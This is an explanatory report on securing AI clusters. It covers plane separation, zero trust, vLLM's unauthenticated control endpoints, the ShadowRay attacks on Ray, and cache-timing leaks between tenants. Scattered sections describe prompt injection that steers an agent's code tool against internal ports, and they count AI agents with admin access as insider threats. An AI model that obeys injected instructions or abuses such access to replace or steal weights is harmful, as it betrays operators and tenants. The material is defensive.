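# Securing AI infrastructure: separate control and data planes, zero-trust authentication and flow control

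## The parts of an AI cluster and the principles for securing it

An AI cluster is a group of servers, each with several graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips, connected by fast networks so that they can train and run AI models as one machine. Its most valuable contents are usually the model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, because anyone who copies them can run the model. A cluster also runs code for several groups of users at once, and its administrative interfaces let a single command stop a job, replace a model or wipe a server.

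Cloud companies, hardware makers and standards bodies recommend that operators of an AI cluster keep administrative functions separate from ordinary traffic, avoid trusting a connection because of where it comes from, apply the same authentication on every path, and limit which data may flow and how fast. These four measures are older than the current AI boom, and it is partly an open question how well they apply to AI. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), write that AI data centers still lack established security standards. The draft, which was open for comment until September 25, 2026, adapts NIST's earlier work on supercomputers. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has surveyed the most widely used general standards to find where their assumptions about architecture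 and enforcement do not hold for AI.

### An example cluster

The following example is a hypothetical cluster of 64 servers with eight GPUs each, or 512 GPUs in total. NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Architecture* gives standard designs for ordinary companies that range from 4 to 32 servers, with up to 256 GPUs. The example cluster is twice the size of the largest of these, but far smaller than the biggest training clusters, which have tens of thousands of chips.

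The cluster holds one model with 500 billion parameters. Each parameter takes two bytes, as in common 16-bit formats, so the weights take up 1 TB. Two tenants share the machines. A tenant is a customer or team that shares a cluster and should not be able to affect the others using it. Here, a training team improves the model, and a serving team runs it for customers, producing 100,000 output tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. A single link of 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) per second connects the cluster to the outside.

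### The path of a prompt

A customer's prompt arrives over the external link at the gateway, the server that checks requests and passes them on. The gateway verifies the customer's credentials and counts the tokens the customer has used. It can refuse requests from a customer who has sent too many, and it can filter the text for forbidden or sensitive content. Then it picks a serving engine, such as the open-source vLLM, which loads a model onto GPUs and answers requests.

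The 1 TB of weights does not fit in the memory of one GPU in this cluster, so the serving engine spreads it over several GPUs, which have to exchange partial results for every token. Within a rack, they can use NVLink, NVIDIA's short-range connection between GPUs. Between racks, they use a network such as InfiniBand. The model produces its answer one token at a time. To avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for each new token, the engine keeps intermediate results in GPU memory, in the key-value (KV) cache. This cache encodes the customer's text, so it should have the same protection as the prompt.

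In larger deployments, KV caches also travel between servers. vLLM's *Security* page warns that all communication between servers in a vLLM deployment, including KV cache transfers, is insecure by default, and tells operators to put the servers on an isolated network.

The finished tokens return to the customer through the gateway, which can inspect and log them. Traffic between the cluster and the outside is called north-south, and traffic between machines inside the cluster is called east-west. Some prompts never cross the boundary, because AI agents, programs in which a model chooses and carries out actions, may run inside the cluster and call the model from there. Guo and Tomlinson note that a gateway may then sit among the computing servers.

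### The path of a training job

A researcher on the training team logs in and submits a job, which consists of a program, the location of its data and a request for a number of GPUs. A scheduler such as Slurm or Kubernetes assigns servers to the job and starts the program on them.

The program reads its training data from storage in large batches. Most raw data sits in an object store, which keeps each item as a self-contained unit and supports little more than storing and retrieving them. The data enters the store through a data transfer node, a server that moves large files between the cluster and outside storage. This node matters for security because it lets large volumes of data cross the cluster's boundary without passing through the gateway for prompts.

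Each GPU processes its share of a batch and computes gradients, the numbers used to adjust each weight to reduce the model's errors. The GPUs then combine their gradients, an operation called all-reduce, and update the weights. This exchange happens at every training step, in bursts that can congest the network. To speed up the exchange, clusters use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a network card read or write another machine's memory without involving that machine's operating system.

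In the largest data centers, hardware fails daily, sometimes hourly, and Guo and Tomlinson point out that one failed server can halt a training run that lasts several weeks. Jobs therefore save checkpoints, copies of their state from which they can resume. In the example, each checkpoint contains at least the 1 TB of weights, and a long run leaves many of them in storage. A thief doesn't need to break into the serving engine if a late checkpoint is stored somewhere less secure. Once the training team is satisfied with a checkpoint, someone instructs the serving engines to load it. Guo and Tomlinson want a person to approve that step, because otherwise a wrong or unapproved model could go into production by accident.

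Every server has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the motherboard. Administrators reach it over a management network and use it to switch the server off and on, change how it boots and install firmware, whatever the main operating system is doing. An attacker who controls a BMC can therefore bypass many of the server's ordinary defenses.

### The attackers

An outsider starts with only the external link and perhaps a customer account, which is enough for some attacks. The outsider can send prompts that need unusually heavy computation until other customers get no answers, or can send huge numbers of ordinary prompts and train a cheaper imitation of the model on the replies, which is known as distillation. Each request in a distillation attack may be legitimate by itself, so checking credentials will not reveal the attack.

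A malicious tenant already runs code on the cluster. Tenants normally work inside containers or virtual machines, which are software environments meant to keep them apart, but a flaw in one may let a tenant reach the host. If nobody clears a GPU's memory between jobs, the next tenant may find remnants of the previous tenant's data. Guo and Tomlinson also cite research in which attackers degraded the accuracy of a model on a GPU using Rowhammer-style methods, which disturb memory cells by repeatedly accessing neighboring cells.

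Attackers can also hijack a program that the owners installed themselves. In December 2022 attackers planted a malicious package named torchtriton among the dependencies of PyTorch, a standard library for training models. They can redirect an AI agent without changing its code by hiding instructions in a document it reads, an attack called prompt injection. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) warned in *Zero Trust Architecture*, NIST's main document on the subject, that an attacker might trick a software agent into doing something the attacker had no right to do. They added that such agents may face weaker login requirements than people, such as a simple key where a human administrator would need a second factor.

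Insiders are employees, contractors and administrators who abuse their legitimate permissions or leak something by mistake. Guo and Tomlinson also count autonomous AI agents as insiders, which seems right as far as permissions go, because an agent with administrator access can do as much damage as a human administrator.

The last attacker to consider is the operator of the hardware. A company that rents its cluster depends on people it does not employ. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" in which users want their data kept private, model owners want their weights safe from theft and sabotage, and operators want protection from the code that tenants bring. Network rules do little against an operator, who can rewrite them. The main technical defense is a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area whose memory the host's operating system and administrators cannot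 read. It is used together with attestation, in which the hardware provides signed evidence of its identity and the software it has loaded.

### Control plane and data plane

The terms control plane and data plane come from routers. A router's data plane performs its main function, moving packets of data according to rules, and its control plane creates and distributes those rules. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* gives this origin and applies the same division to the services of AWS, Amazon's cloud company. In those services, the control plane consists of the administrative interfaces that create, describe, update, delete and list resources, and the data plane performs the service's main function. For example, launching a virtual server is a control plane action, and the running server is part of the data plane.

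The control plane is usually more complicated than the data plane. To launch one virtual server, AWS's software has to find a physical machine with room, allocate network interfaces, prepare a disk volume, generate credentials and add firewall rules, among other things. A data plane has fewer components, so AWS concludes that it is statistically less likely to fail. AWS therefore argues for separating the planes to improve performance and availability, and advises that recovery from a failure should not depend on the control plane. Its *Static stability* page explains this design.

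Security is another reason to separate the control and data planes. A customer who sends prompts does not need to reach the interface that replaces the model, but if both are on the same network, a flaw in an unrelated program there could let the customer reach it. Rose and colleagues therefore require the components that decide on access to communicate over a logically separate network that ordinary machines cannot reach directly. This network can be physically separate but does not have to be.

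In the example cluster, control plane actions include submitting a job to the scheduler, rebooting a server through its BMC, changing a customer's limits at the gateway and ordering new weights into service. The data plane carries prompts, output tokens, KV caches and gradients. Some operations use both planes. Loading a new model starts with a short command and then moves 1 TB of weights from storage to the GPUs, so protecting only the command interface leaves the weights exposed in transit. The distinction also affects logging. For Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* equates management events with control plane operations and says that the CloudTrail logging service records them by default, while data events cost extra.

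A 2026 proposal from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, uses the word "plane" differently. Its "dual plane" model puts the weights, training data, inference pipeline and model interfaces in one plane, the model architecture, and load balancers, gateways, storage and monitoring in the other, the services architecture. ISACA argues that models, unlike ordinary IT systems, give varying outputs to the same input, so the two fail differently and need different safeguards and owners. This division may help an organization assign responsibilities, but it does not separate administration from use, because answering a prompt and replacing the weights both fall within the model architecture. An organization that adopted it in full could still let customers reach its administrative interfaces.

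### Zero trust

Older company networks relied on a firewall to inspect traffic at the perimeter. Anyone inside could reach many machines, so an intruder could move from one to the next, which security engineers call lateral movement. The Jericho Forum, an industry group, publicized the case against this arrangement in 2004, and John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, later coined the name zero trust for the alternative.

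Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a collection of concepts for making accurate access decisions, request by request and with the least privilege necessary, "in the face of a network viewed as compromised." A machine is not trusted just because it is on the internal network. Rose and colleagues compare the perimeter to an airport, where everyone who has passed the one security checkpoint is trusted. The boarding area is then an implicit trust zone. A checkpoint cannot apply further rules to people who have passed it, so checkpoints should be as close as possible to what they protect, and each zone should be small.

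The policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and the policy enforcement point, which sits in the path of the traffic, carries out the decision. Suppose a serving engine in the example cluster sends a request to read the weights from storage. An enforcement point in front of the storage system receives the request and forwards it to the decision point. One part of the decision point, the policy engine, checks the serving engine's identity, the condition of its server and the organization's rules, then grants or denies access and logs the result. If access is granted, another part, the policy administrator, issues any credential needed for the session and configures the enforcement point to open the path. If the policy engine later withdraws its approval, the policy administrator has the enforcement point close the connection.

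The enforcement point has to exchange messages on both the control plane and the data plane. It therefore connects the two planes even when they are otherwise strictly separated, which makes it worth attacking.

Rose and colleagues list seven tenets of zero trust. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect. All communication gets the same protection wherever it takes place. Access lasts for one session and does not extend to other resources. Access decisions depend on current evidence, such as the software version on the requesting machine or a departure from its usual behavior. The organization monitors the condition of all its machines, rechecks identity and permission during each session, and uses what it learns to improve its rules. The tenets do not cover anonymous members of the public, and they apply only partly to paying customers, since a company can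 require strong logins from them but cannot manage their laptops.

Zero trust should stop an intruder who has taken over one component from going further, but it does not protect what that component can already access. A serving engine must have the weights in order to work, so an attacker who takes it over can access them too. Guo and Tomlinson, who recommend zero trust for AI data centers, therefore overstate its protection when they write that it prevents an attacker from stealing the model even after one component is compromised. Rose and colleagues are more careful, writing that an attacker with valid credentials may still reach everything the account is allowed to reach. Zero trust also concentrates risk in the decision point, where an administrator who changes the rules, by malice or by mistake, can open or block any path.

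### Authentication and authorization

Authentication verifies who or what is making a request, and authorization determines what that person or program may do. A serving engine can prove its identity and still lack permission to delete a checkpoint, but a system that checks only identity would allow the deletion.

Programs need identities, just as people need logins. A workload identity is a verifiable name issued to a running program. Two programs can use these identities to set up mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which each side proves its identity to the other with a certificate. In ordinary web browsing, usually only the website proves its identity this way.

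AI agents make it harder to tell who is acting. Red Hat, which sells the OpenShift platform for running software in containers, distinguishes five identities that may be involved in a single request: the human user, the application, each component involved, the tools that the application calls, and the model that produced the plan. Problems often start when these identities share one credential for "the agent", because the agent can then do for any user what it could do for the most privileged one. Red Hat also insists that authorization must never depend on how the model interprets a request. The model may propose an action, but ordinary software with fixed rules must decide whether to allow it.

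### Two meanings of flow control

Network engineers use flow control to slow a fast sender so that a slower receiver does not run out of room and lose data. AI clusters depend on this general kind of pacing because all-reduce produces bursts of traffic. The pacing is meant to improve performance and does not prevent theft, since it would help a transfer of stolen weights as much as any other transfer.

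In security, flow control means restricting where information may go. A rule might let weights pass from storage to a serving engine but not from a serving engine to the internet. Data leaving the cluster or a protected part of it is called egress, and this is the direction that matters most for protecting weights. A cap on the rate of egress limits how much a thief can remove before somebody notices, so it is useful even when the receiver could accept data much faster. Flow control for an AI cluster therefore means rules on which data may move between its parts, in which direction, at what rate and in what volume. Guo and Tomlinson list rate limiting among the functions of the gateway and add that some high-security data centers can also limit the rate of traffic through their entry and exit points.

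### Who recommends what

The main suppliers recommend different combinations of the four measures. AWS's *Security* guidance for generative AI recommends least privilege, private network communication, and monitoring and control on both planes. AWS's *Layer 3* guidance proposes separate roles for evaluating models, ordinary use, and working with versions trained on company data.

NVIDIA's BlueField Astra design enforces network rules in hardware. A data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and operating system, controls all network traffic to and from a server, and the cloud provider sets the rules through a separate port. NVIDIA's security software for these cards includes zero-trust access to file storage. Red Hat's platform offers firewalls for outgoing connections and network policies for traffic between services. Cisco sells a modular design for AI data centers,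 developed with NVIDIA. Cisco (2026) lists zone segmentation and runtime segmentation among the design's layers of protection. Segmentation divides a network into parts and controls the traffic between them, which is a looser idea than separating the control and data planes.

| Organization | Separating the planes | Zero trust and authentication | Flow control | Sells products for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
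| AWS | Monitoring and control on both planes | Least privilege, separate roles | Private network paths, response filters | Yes |
| NVIDIA | Network rules set through a separate port | Zero-trust access to file storage | Enforcement in network hardware | Yes |
| Red Hat | Login and permission checks on the Kubernetes control plane | Authentication and authorization at every hop | Rules between services, egress firewalls | Yes |
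| Cisco | Zone segmentation | Runtime segmentation | Firewalls on AI servers | Yes |
| NIST | Logically separate planes | Continuous checks on users, devices and programs | Rate limits at gateways | No |

The agreement among these organizations is weaker evidence than it looks, because four of the five sell what they recommend and they are not independent of one another. Cisco, for example, runs its firewall technology on NVIDIA's BlueField cards. NIST has nothing to sell, but its endorsement of zero trust does not extend to products labeled "zero trust." *Architecture and Builds*, a guide to trial systems NIST built in a laboratory, describes zero trust as a set of concepts and principles, with no technical specification to comply with. A buyer therefore has to check what a product enforces, on which paths, and whether the protection is switched on. Red Hat, for example, describes mutual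 TLS in its AI platform as protecting every connection "when enabled."

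## Keeping administrative functions apart from user requests in model serving

Customers send requests to the serving stack all day, so they can easily reach by accident any administrative function exposed alongside the customer interface. To keep the two apart, an operator first lists every interface in the stack and identifies which ones let a caller change the service rather than only use it. The operator then gives those interfaces their own ports, network and credentials.

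Some interfaces are hard to classify as administrative or user-facing. A prompt uses memory and GPU time but doesn't alter the model that other customers use, whereas pausing the engine affects everyone. An interface that only displays the server's configuration changes nothing, but it belongs with the administrative functions because customers don't need it and attackers find it useful.

The gateway also belongs on the list, because administrators use it to set customers' limits and store credentials. LiteLLM is a gateway program that can pass requests to outside model providers. *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found 294 of 3,074 exposed LiteLLM gateways accepted "sk-1234", an example admin key. The key revealed the owners' credentials for model providers and, in tests, gave access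 to cloud permissions. If those gateways had accepted admin keys only from a management network, a stranger on the internet could not have used the key even after guessing it.

### vLLM's endpoints

vLLM's *Security* page has enough detail to work through the procedure. vLLM runs one HTTP server, on which each function has its own endpoint, an address to which programs send one kind of request. The table sorts the main endpoints by plane.

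| Plane | Endpoints | What a caller can do | API key required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | `/v1/chat/completions`, `/v1/completions`, `/v1/responses` | Generate text | Yes |
| Data | `/v1/embeddings`, `/v1/audio/transcriptions` | Turn text into vectors, or speech into text | Yes |
| Data | `/invocations` | Run the same functions in the format of Amazon's SageMaker service | No |
| Data | `/classify`, `/score`, `/rerank`, `/pooling` | Classify, score or sort texts | No |
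| Control | `/pause`, `/resume`, `/abort_requests` | Stop or restart generation, discard requests in progress | No |
| Control | `/init_weight_transfer_engine`, `/update_weights` | Replace the model's weights | No |
| Control | `/scale_elastic_ep` | Change the size of the deployment | No |
| Control | `/v1/load_lora_adapter`, `/v1/unload_lora_adapter` | Add or remove an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behavior | Yes; off by default |
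| Control | `/collective_rpc`, `/sleep`, `/server_info` | Run internal commands, suspend the engine, read its configuration | No; development mode only |
| Control | `/is_paused`, `/load`, `/version` | Read the server's state | No |

vLLM checks its API key only on paths that begin with `/v1` and a few similar prefixes, so setting a key does not protect the whole server. Its developers list 26 endpoints that require the key and 32 that do not, although 11 of the 32 exist only if the operator turns on an option such as development mode.

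Whether an endpoint requires the key has little to do with whether it belongs to the control plane or the data plane. Anyone who can reach the server can call `/update_weights` without a key and change the model for every customer. Loading an adapter requires the same key as chatting, so anyone who holds that key could also load an adapter if the operator has enabled that function. A caller without a key can also generate text through `/invocations`.

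The weight endpoints exist for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model generates answers and then learns from ratings of them. The training program must repeatedly load new weights into the engine, and restarting the engine each time would be slow. An engine that only serves customers may not need these endpoints, but vLLM lists them for any server that generates text.

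The page lists `/inference/v1/generate` both as a protected endpoint and as a way to bypass authentication. An operator can check which endpoints require a key by calling them all without one on a test server.

vLLM also has an optional second interface that uses gRPC, a protocol for calls between programs. It has its own port, but that port carries both an inference service and a control service, with no authentication, authorization or encryption on either. Anyone who reaches it can generate text, pause the engine, put it to sleep or start a weight update that the operator has configured. The gRPC port uses the same host address as the HTTP server, so turning it on may expose it to customers unless a firewall blocks them.

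The inventory should also cover files and plugins. vLLM keeps compiled code and other working files in a cache directory and loads them without verifying their integrity. Some of the file formats can execute arbitrary code, so anyone who can write to that directory may be able to take over the engine. Plugins can add endpoints under any path, and a faulty or malicious one can silently replace an existing endpoint such as `/v1/chat/completions`. vLLM loads endpoint plugins only if the operator names them. The vLLM developers suggest checking the running server's routes to be certain what it offers.

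### A proxy that allows only named endpoints

vLLM's HTTP server uses one port for both planes, so a firewall that filters by port cannot separate them. vLLM's developers recommend a reverse proxy, a server that receives requests on behalf of another and decides which ones to forward. Nginx and Envoy are common choices, and a gateway for prompts can do the same job. The operator gives the proxy an allowlist of the endpoints that users need, and the proxy rejects all other requests. The proxy can also add its own authentication, rate limits and logs.

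An allowlist is safer than a list of forbidden endpoints because a new version of vLLM, or a plugin, may add unexpected endpoints. The proxy will block these until someone adds them to the allowlist. However, the proxy checks the path of a request, not the code that handles it, so it cannot detect a plugin that has taken over a permitted path.

In the example cluster, the serving team could let customers reach `/v1/chat/completions`, `/v1/responses` and `/v1/models`, which lists the available models, through one proxy. A second proxy on the management network would forward calls to `/pause`, `/resume` and the weight endpoints, and accept credentials only from administrators and the program that deploys new models. A firewall on each server would accept connections to the engine's port only from these two proxies.

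Without the firewall, an attacker already on the internal network could bypass the proxies, connect directly to the engine and replace its weights without any credentials. Even with the firewall, the gateway must be able to reach the engine's port, so an attacker who takes over the gateway can call any endpoint on that port.

Operators can narrow this gap by making the engine accept HTTP connections only from its own machine and running a small proxy beside it. The proxy can require mutual TLS and restrict the gateway's identity to the chat endpoints, which fits the advice of Rose and colleagues to put checkpoints close to what they protect. The operator must also configure and patch the proxy on each of these machines, and malicious code running there could still bypass it.

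Outsiders can sometimes use the engine to get past the firewall. vLLM accepts prompts that contain links to images, audio or video, and its server fetches the files. A customer can instead supply the address of an internal service, an attack called server-side request forgery (SSRF). The request then comes from the engine's server, which other internal services may trust. One possible target is a cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address that gives a virtual server information about itself, often including credentials. vLLM's developers advise operators to restrict these links to named domains. They also suggest turning off redirects, because a permitted site could otherwise redirect the engine to a forbidden address.

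A demonstration tool for vLLM, off by default, lets a model write and run Python code. The code runs in a container that has no network isolation unless the operator adds it, so it may be able to reach internal services. A customer could use a prompt, or an attacker could use instructions hidden in a document, to make the code attack the engine's unprotected ports from inside. vLLM's developers suggest that operators who need this function in production build a more isolated environment for it.

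### Kubernetes and the model registry

Kubernetes starts and stops the containers in many AI clusters, and its API is a control plane for everything that runs in them. A caller with broad permissions can create containers, attach storage to them and read stored passwords. That caller can therefore replace a serving engine without calling any of vLLM's endpoints. In the example cluster, the administrators, the deployment program and Kubernetes' own components need access to this API, but customers and the gateway do not.

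Serving containers do not need access to the Kubernetes API, but Kubernetes normally gives them a credential for it anyway. The credential belongs to a service account, an identity for programs, and the default account can do very little. If a team gives that account extra permissions to make a tool work, every container that uses the account gets them too. An attacker who took over a serving engine could then use its credential to start a new container, attach the storage that holds the training team's checkpoints and copy them. Operators can prevent this by setting `automountServiceAccountToken` to false for serving containers, which stops Kubernetes from putting the credential in them.

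Other credentials may reach these containers by accident. vLLM can use Ray, an open-source framework for running programs on many machines, to spread a model over several servers. vLLM's developers explain that the main process may then copy all of its environment variables to the workers, except for a short list that vLLM or the operator has excluded. Many programs keep passwords in environment variables, so a key to the company's cloud storage could end up on every server that runs part of the model. Another process under the same user account may be able to read it.

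Operators can add names to the list of exclusions, but a new secret is unprotected if somebody forgets to list it. Keeping secrets out of the environment is more reliable, and vLLM's developers also recommend it. Secrets can go in a secrets manager or a separate file instead.

A model registry is a catalog of trained models that often records which version should be in production. If the serving engines load whatever version is listed there, write access to the registry is as powerful as access to `/update_weights`. The serving team could let training jobs add new versions but not mark them as ready for production. Serving engines would have read-only access, and a person would approve the change to production, as Guo and Tomlinson recommend. The storage behind the registry needs the same restrictions, because a training job that can overwrite an approved model's files can replace the model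 without changing its catalog entry.

Arghire (2026) reported in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* that hackers were using a critical flaw in MLflow, an open-source program that includes a model registry, to steal credentials and secrets. The flaw also allowed server-side request forgery (SSRF), so attackers could send requests to internal addresses through the MLflow server. If the stolen credentials allow writes to model storage, an attacker can replace a model regardless of the permissions set in the registry.

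### The attacks on Ray

Ray's dashboard has an interface for submitting jobs, and a job can be any program. Until November 2025, Ray had no built-in authentication for this interface, so anyone who could connect to it could run code on the cluster. This also affects vLLM deployments that use Ray, because vLLM treats the Ray cluster as a single trust domain. Even a carefully configured proxy in front of vLLM does not protect the cluster if an attacker can reach the Ray dashboard behind it.

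*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes two campaigns uncovered by the security company Oligo, where Lumelsky and Elbaz work. Oligo disclosed the first in March 2024, and TechRadar's *Ray clusters hijacked and turned into crypto miners by shadowy new botnet* dates it to between September 2023 and March 2024. The attackers compromised thousands of servers and used them to mine cryptocurrency, steal secrets and copy data from running AI workloads.

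The second campaign, by different attackers, may have begun in September 2024, but Oligo identified it in early November 2025. By then, Lumelsky and Elbaz found more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The number of victims is unknown but lower. Some of the servers were honeypots, decoys researchers use to observe attackers, and Oligo confirmed only a portion of the total as vulnerable or compromised.

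The attackers first sent jobs to many Ray servers with a command to contact an internet address they were watching, which showed them which servers would run their code. A later job listed all the machines in the victim's cluster and used Ray's own scheduler to start a program on each, so the attackers could spread without exploiting another flaw. They limited themselves to about 60% of the processors to avoid attention, gave their programs the names of ordinary system processes, and had infected machines fetch new instructions every 15 minutes.

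The attackers particularly targeted clusters with NVIDIA A100 GPUs. They mined cryptocurrency on the GPUs while Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU use. They also searched for AWS credentials, and one of their remote connections stayed open for 22 hours. GitLab removed the attackers' account on November 5, but by November 10 they were distributing their software through GitHub. When GitHub took down their repository on November 17, they opened another the same day.

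Lumelsky and Elbaz put the rental price of an A100 at $3 to $4 an hour, so 60% of the example cluster's 512 GPUs would be worth about $900 to $1,200 an hour. For an AI company, though, stolen computing time may be a smaller loss than stolen weights from a serving engine's memory.

Ray's developers did not directly fix the flaw behind both campaigns because they do not consider it a flaw. Tenable's entry on it, *CVE-2023-48022*, records their position that Ray is not meant for use outside a strictly controlled network. Ray's *Security* page explains that Ray is designed to run the code it receives and doesn't distinguish a tuning experiment from the installation of a rootkit, software that hides an intruder. Ray also doesn't isolate jobs from one another or control what each developer may do, so users who need isolation should create separate Ray clusters and enforce the boundaries outside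 Ray.

The developers are right that a program built to run arbitrary code cannot protect itself by inspecting that code. It can still check who submits the code, and the developers now recommend this on their own page. Their argument also depended on users following the documentation, which many did not. And it requires operators to trust everyone on the internal network, which is the assumption that zero trust was meant to replace.

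A second flaw put even developers who ran Ray only on their own laptops at risk. Saglam (2026) explains the attack in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, written for Anyscale, the company that develops Ray. To stop web pages from submitting jobs, Ray rejected requests whose User-Agent, the label with which a browser identifies itself, began with "Mozilla," but scripts in Firefox and Safari can change this label. The researchers who discovered the flaw combined this with DNS rebinding, which makes a browser treat the attacker's website and a program on the visitor's own machine as the same site. An attacker could then run commands on the laptop of a developer who visited a malicious page or saw a malicious advertisement.

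Ray 2.52.0 fixed this flaw in November 2025. On August 17, 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalog of flaws that attackers are known to exploit and gave federal civilian agencies three days to deal with it.

Ray's developers left a similar gap when they blocked browser requests that use POST and PUT, the methods that create or change things on a server, but not those that use DELETE. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source software flaws, this let a web page shut down Ray's serving component or delete jobs in version 2.53 and earlier. Version 2.54 fixed the problem. An endpoint inventory should therefore include the methods that each address accepts, and a proxy's allowlist should restrict them.

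*Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) describes Ray's first built-in authentication, added in version 2.52.0. It requires every request to carry a token, a secret string shared by all parts of the cluster. Saglam called the feature "opt-out," but the security firm VulnCheck found that it was off by default in version 2.52.0. VulnCheck rated the severity of this default 9.3 out of 10, and the feature was still optional in August 2026.

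According to Ray's current documentation, token authentication is on by default for local clusters from version 2.59 and for all clusters from version 2.61. In version 2.59, however, if an operator starts a cluster with `ray start --head` and no token exists, Ray displays a warning and runs without authentication. Operators of earlier versions have to set `RAY_AUTH_MODE=token` themselves.

A token keeps outsiders from using the cluster but does not limit what anyone who has it can do. Every machine and user has the same token, and according to Ray's guide for version 2.61, it never expires and travels unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption. An attacker who takes over one worker can therefore find the token there and submit jobs to the whole cluster.

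When Ray runs on Kubernetes, a management program called KubeRay can create the Ray token and store it as a Kubernetes Secret. Anyone with permission to read that secret through the Kubernetes API can then run code on the Ray cluster. From version 2.55, Ray can use Kubernetes' role-based permissions instead, which should let administrators grant and withdraw each person's access separately. Red Hat's OpenShift AI 3.0 goes further by placing Ray clusters in a controlled network by default, so teams do not have to build one themselves.

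### Tenants who share a cache

Separating the planes keeps customers away from administrative functions but does not isolate them from one another. Two tenants with permission to send prompts may share an engine, and its cache can reveal to one tenant what the other has written.

When a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, vLLM can reuse the KV cache for that shared prefix and process only the rest, so the first token arrives sooner. An attacker can guess how another tenant's prompt begins, send the guess and measure the time to the first token. A fast response suggests that the guess was right.

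vLLM's developers cite research in which this timing distinguished cached from uncached prefixes almost perfectly when the prefixes were only eight tokens long. The attack scored 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the attacker still has to guess the text, standard templates and well-known documents are probably easier targets than original writing. The attacker sends ordinary prompts to a permitted endpoint with valid credentials, so the proxy has no reason to reject them.

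vLLM's defense is a salt, a secret value that accompanies each request. vLLM mixes the salt into the label of the first cached block, and only requests with the same salt can reuse the cached text. An operator can assign a salt to each user or to a group whose members may share. The salt should be long and random, because an attacker who guesses another tenant's salt can attack that tenant as before. vLLM does not use salts unless the requests contain them. In a service with several tenants, the gateway is a good place to add them, provided it overwrites any value that the customer has sent.

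Salts make the cache less useful, and the cache can save a lot of computation. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) covers 28 days in which one developer at the Taiwanese electronics company Pegatron used a coding agent on the company's own hardware. At each step, the agent resends its instructions, tool descriptions and the conversation so far. vLLM took 778 million of the 900 million prompt tokens (86.4%) from its cache. Without the cache, it would have had to process about seven times as many prompt tokens.

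Pegatron's cluster serves several departments. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the departments' code and requests share GPU memory and that vLLM may reuse prefixes across requests. They rely on GPU hardware partitions, separate areas in Kubernetes with strict network rules, mutual TLS and a personal token for each developer to keep the departments apart.

None of these measures would stop the timing attack. The hardware partitions do not extend to the group of GPUs that serves the model. An employee who wants to know what another department is working on already has a valid token and a permitted connection to the same engine.

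A separate salt for each developer would prevent the attack. It would probably add little computation for coding agents, since most of what an agent resends comes from its own earlier work. It would add more for a service in which many customers send short questions after the same long instructions. With 1,000 customers and 5,000 tokens of shared instructions, for example, the engine would have to process 5 million tokens to fill the cache, instead of the 5,000 needed without salts.

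Images and other media create a further risk because customers can attach identifiers to files so that vLLM doesn't have to process a whole file again. If two customers use the same identifier for different files, vLLM uses whichever file arrived first for both. An attacker who knows another customer's identifier can therefore obtain answers about that customer's image. vLLM's developers advise customers to use random identifiers. A gateway could also remove identifiers from requests, so that vLLM identifies each file by its contents, which prevents the mix-up but takes more computation. Salts may not be enough, because vLLM mixes them into the labels of the prefix cache, while the mix-up also affects two other caches for media.

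The operator can avoid shared caches by running a separate engine for each tenant. In the example cluster, each additional engine would need GPU memory for another copy of the 1 TB of weights.

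## Keeping tenants out of the network and hardware controls of a GPU cluster

A proxy in front of the serving engine stops a customer who can only send prompts. But the training team in the example cluster runs its own programs on the GPU servers, so it is already behind the proxy. To keep such a tenant away from other tenants' data and the cluster's controls, the operator has to divide the networks and decide what two tenants may share on one server.

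### Four networks and what they offer an attacker

Most training clusters have four networks, although two of them may run over the same cables. The front-end network connects users to login servers and gateways. The GPU fabric connects GPUs on different servers, the storage network connects servers to their files, and the hardware management network connects administrators to the BMCs. Companies count these networks differently, and Oracle describes three in its GPU clusters, including a back-end network for RDMA.

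| Network | What it carries | What an attacker who controlled it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Front end | Logins, prompts, answers, uploaded data | Read unencrypted traffic, attack login servers and gateways, cut users off |
| GPU fabric | Gradients, KV caches, partial results | Alter a model during training, read customers' text, halt a job |
| Storage | Training data, checkpoints, weights | Copy or replace a model |
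| Hardware management | Commands to the BMCs | Switch servers off, install another operating system or other firmware |

File permissions give the storage network limited protection. NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security* (2024) explains that the connected servers' operating systems usually enforce these permissions. A rogue machine that connects to the file system can therefore ignore them. NIST warns that such a machine would control all the data, could forge packets on the high-speed network and might gain privileges elsewhere. In the example cluster, it could copy or replace every checkpoint.

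An attacker may not need a rogue machine. The servers of a supercomputer delegate authority to one another, so an administrator on one compute server may have the same privileges on all of them, depending on the configuration. A flaw that turns an ordinary user into an administrator is therefore more serious in a cluster than on a single server.

Many baseboard management controllers (BMCs) use the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), through which administrators can install a new operating system on a server that has stopped responding. An attacker with access to the management network could do the same, and patching the server's operating system would not prevent it.

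NIST strongly recommends using several physical networks and says only authorized administrators should be able to reach the one for IPMI. Separate networks are also easier to monitor, and if one fails, administrators can investigate the problem over another.

The guide groups a supercomputer's machines into four zones. Users log in and transfer files through the access zone, the only one with a direct connection to outside networks. Jobs run in the high-performance computing zone, and their files are in the data storage zone. The management zone contains the scheduler, the configuration of the other machines and the logs. To reach it, administrators log in to the access zone and then pass through a further control, such as a bastion host (a hardened entry server) or a private connection with a separate login.

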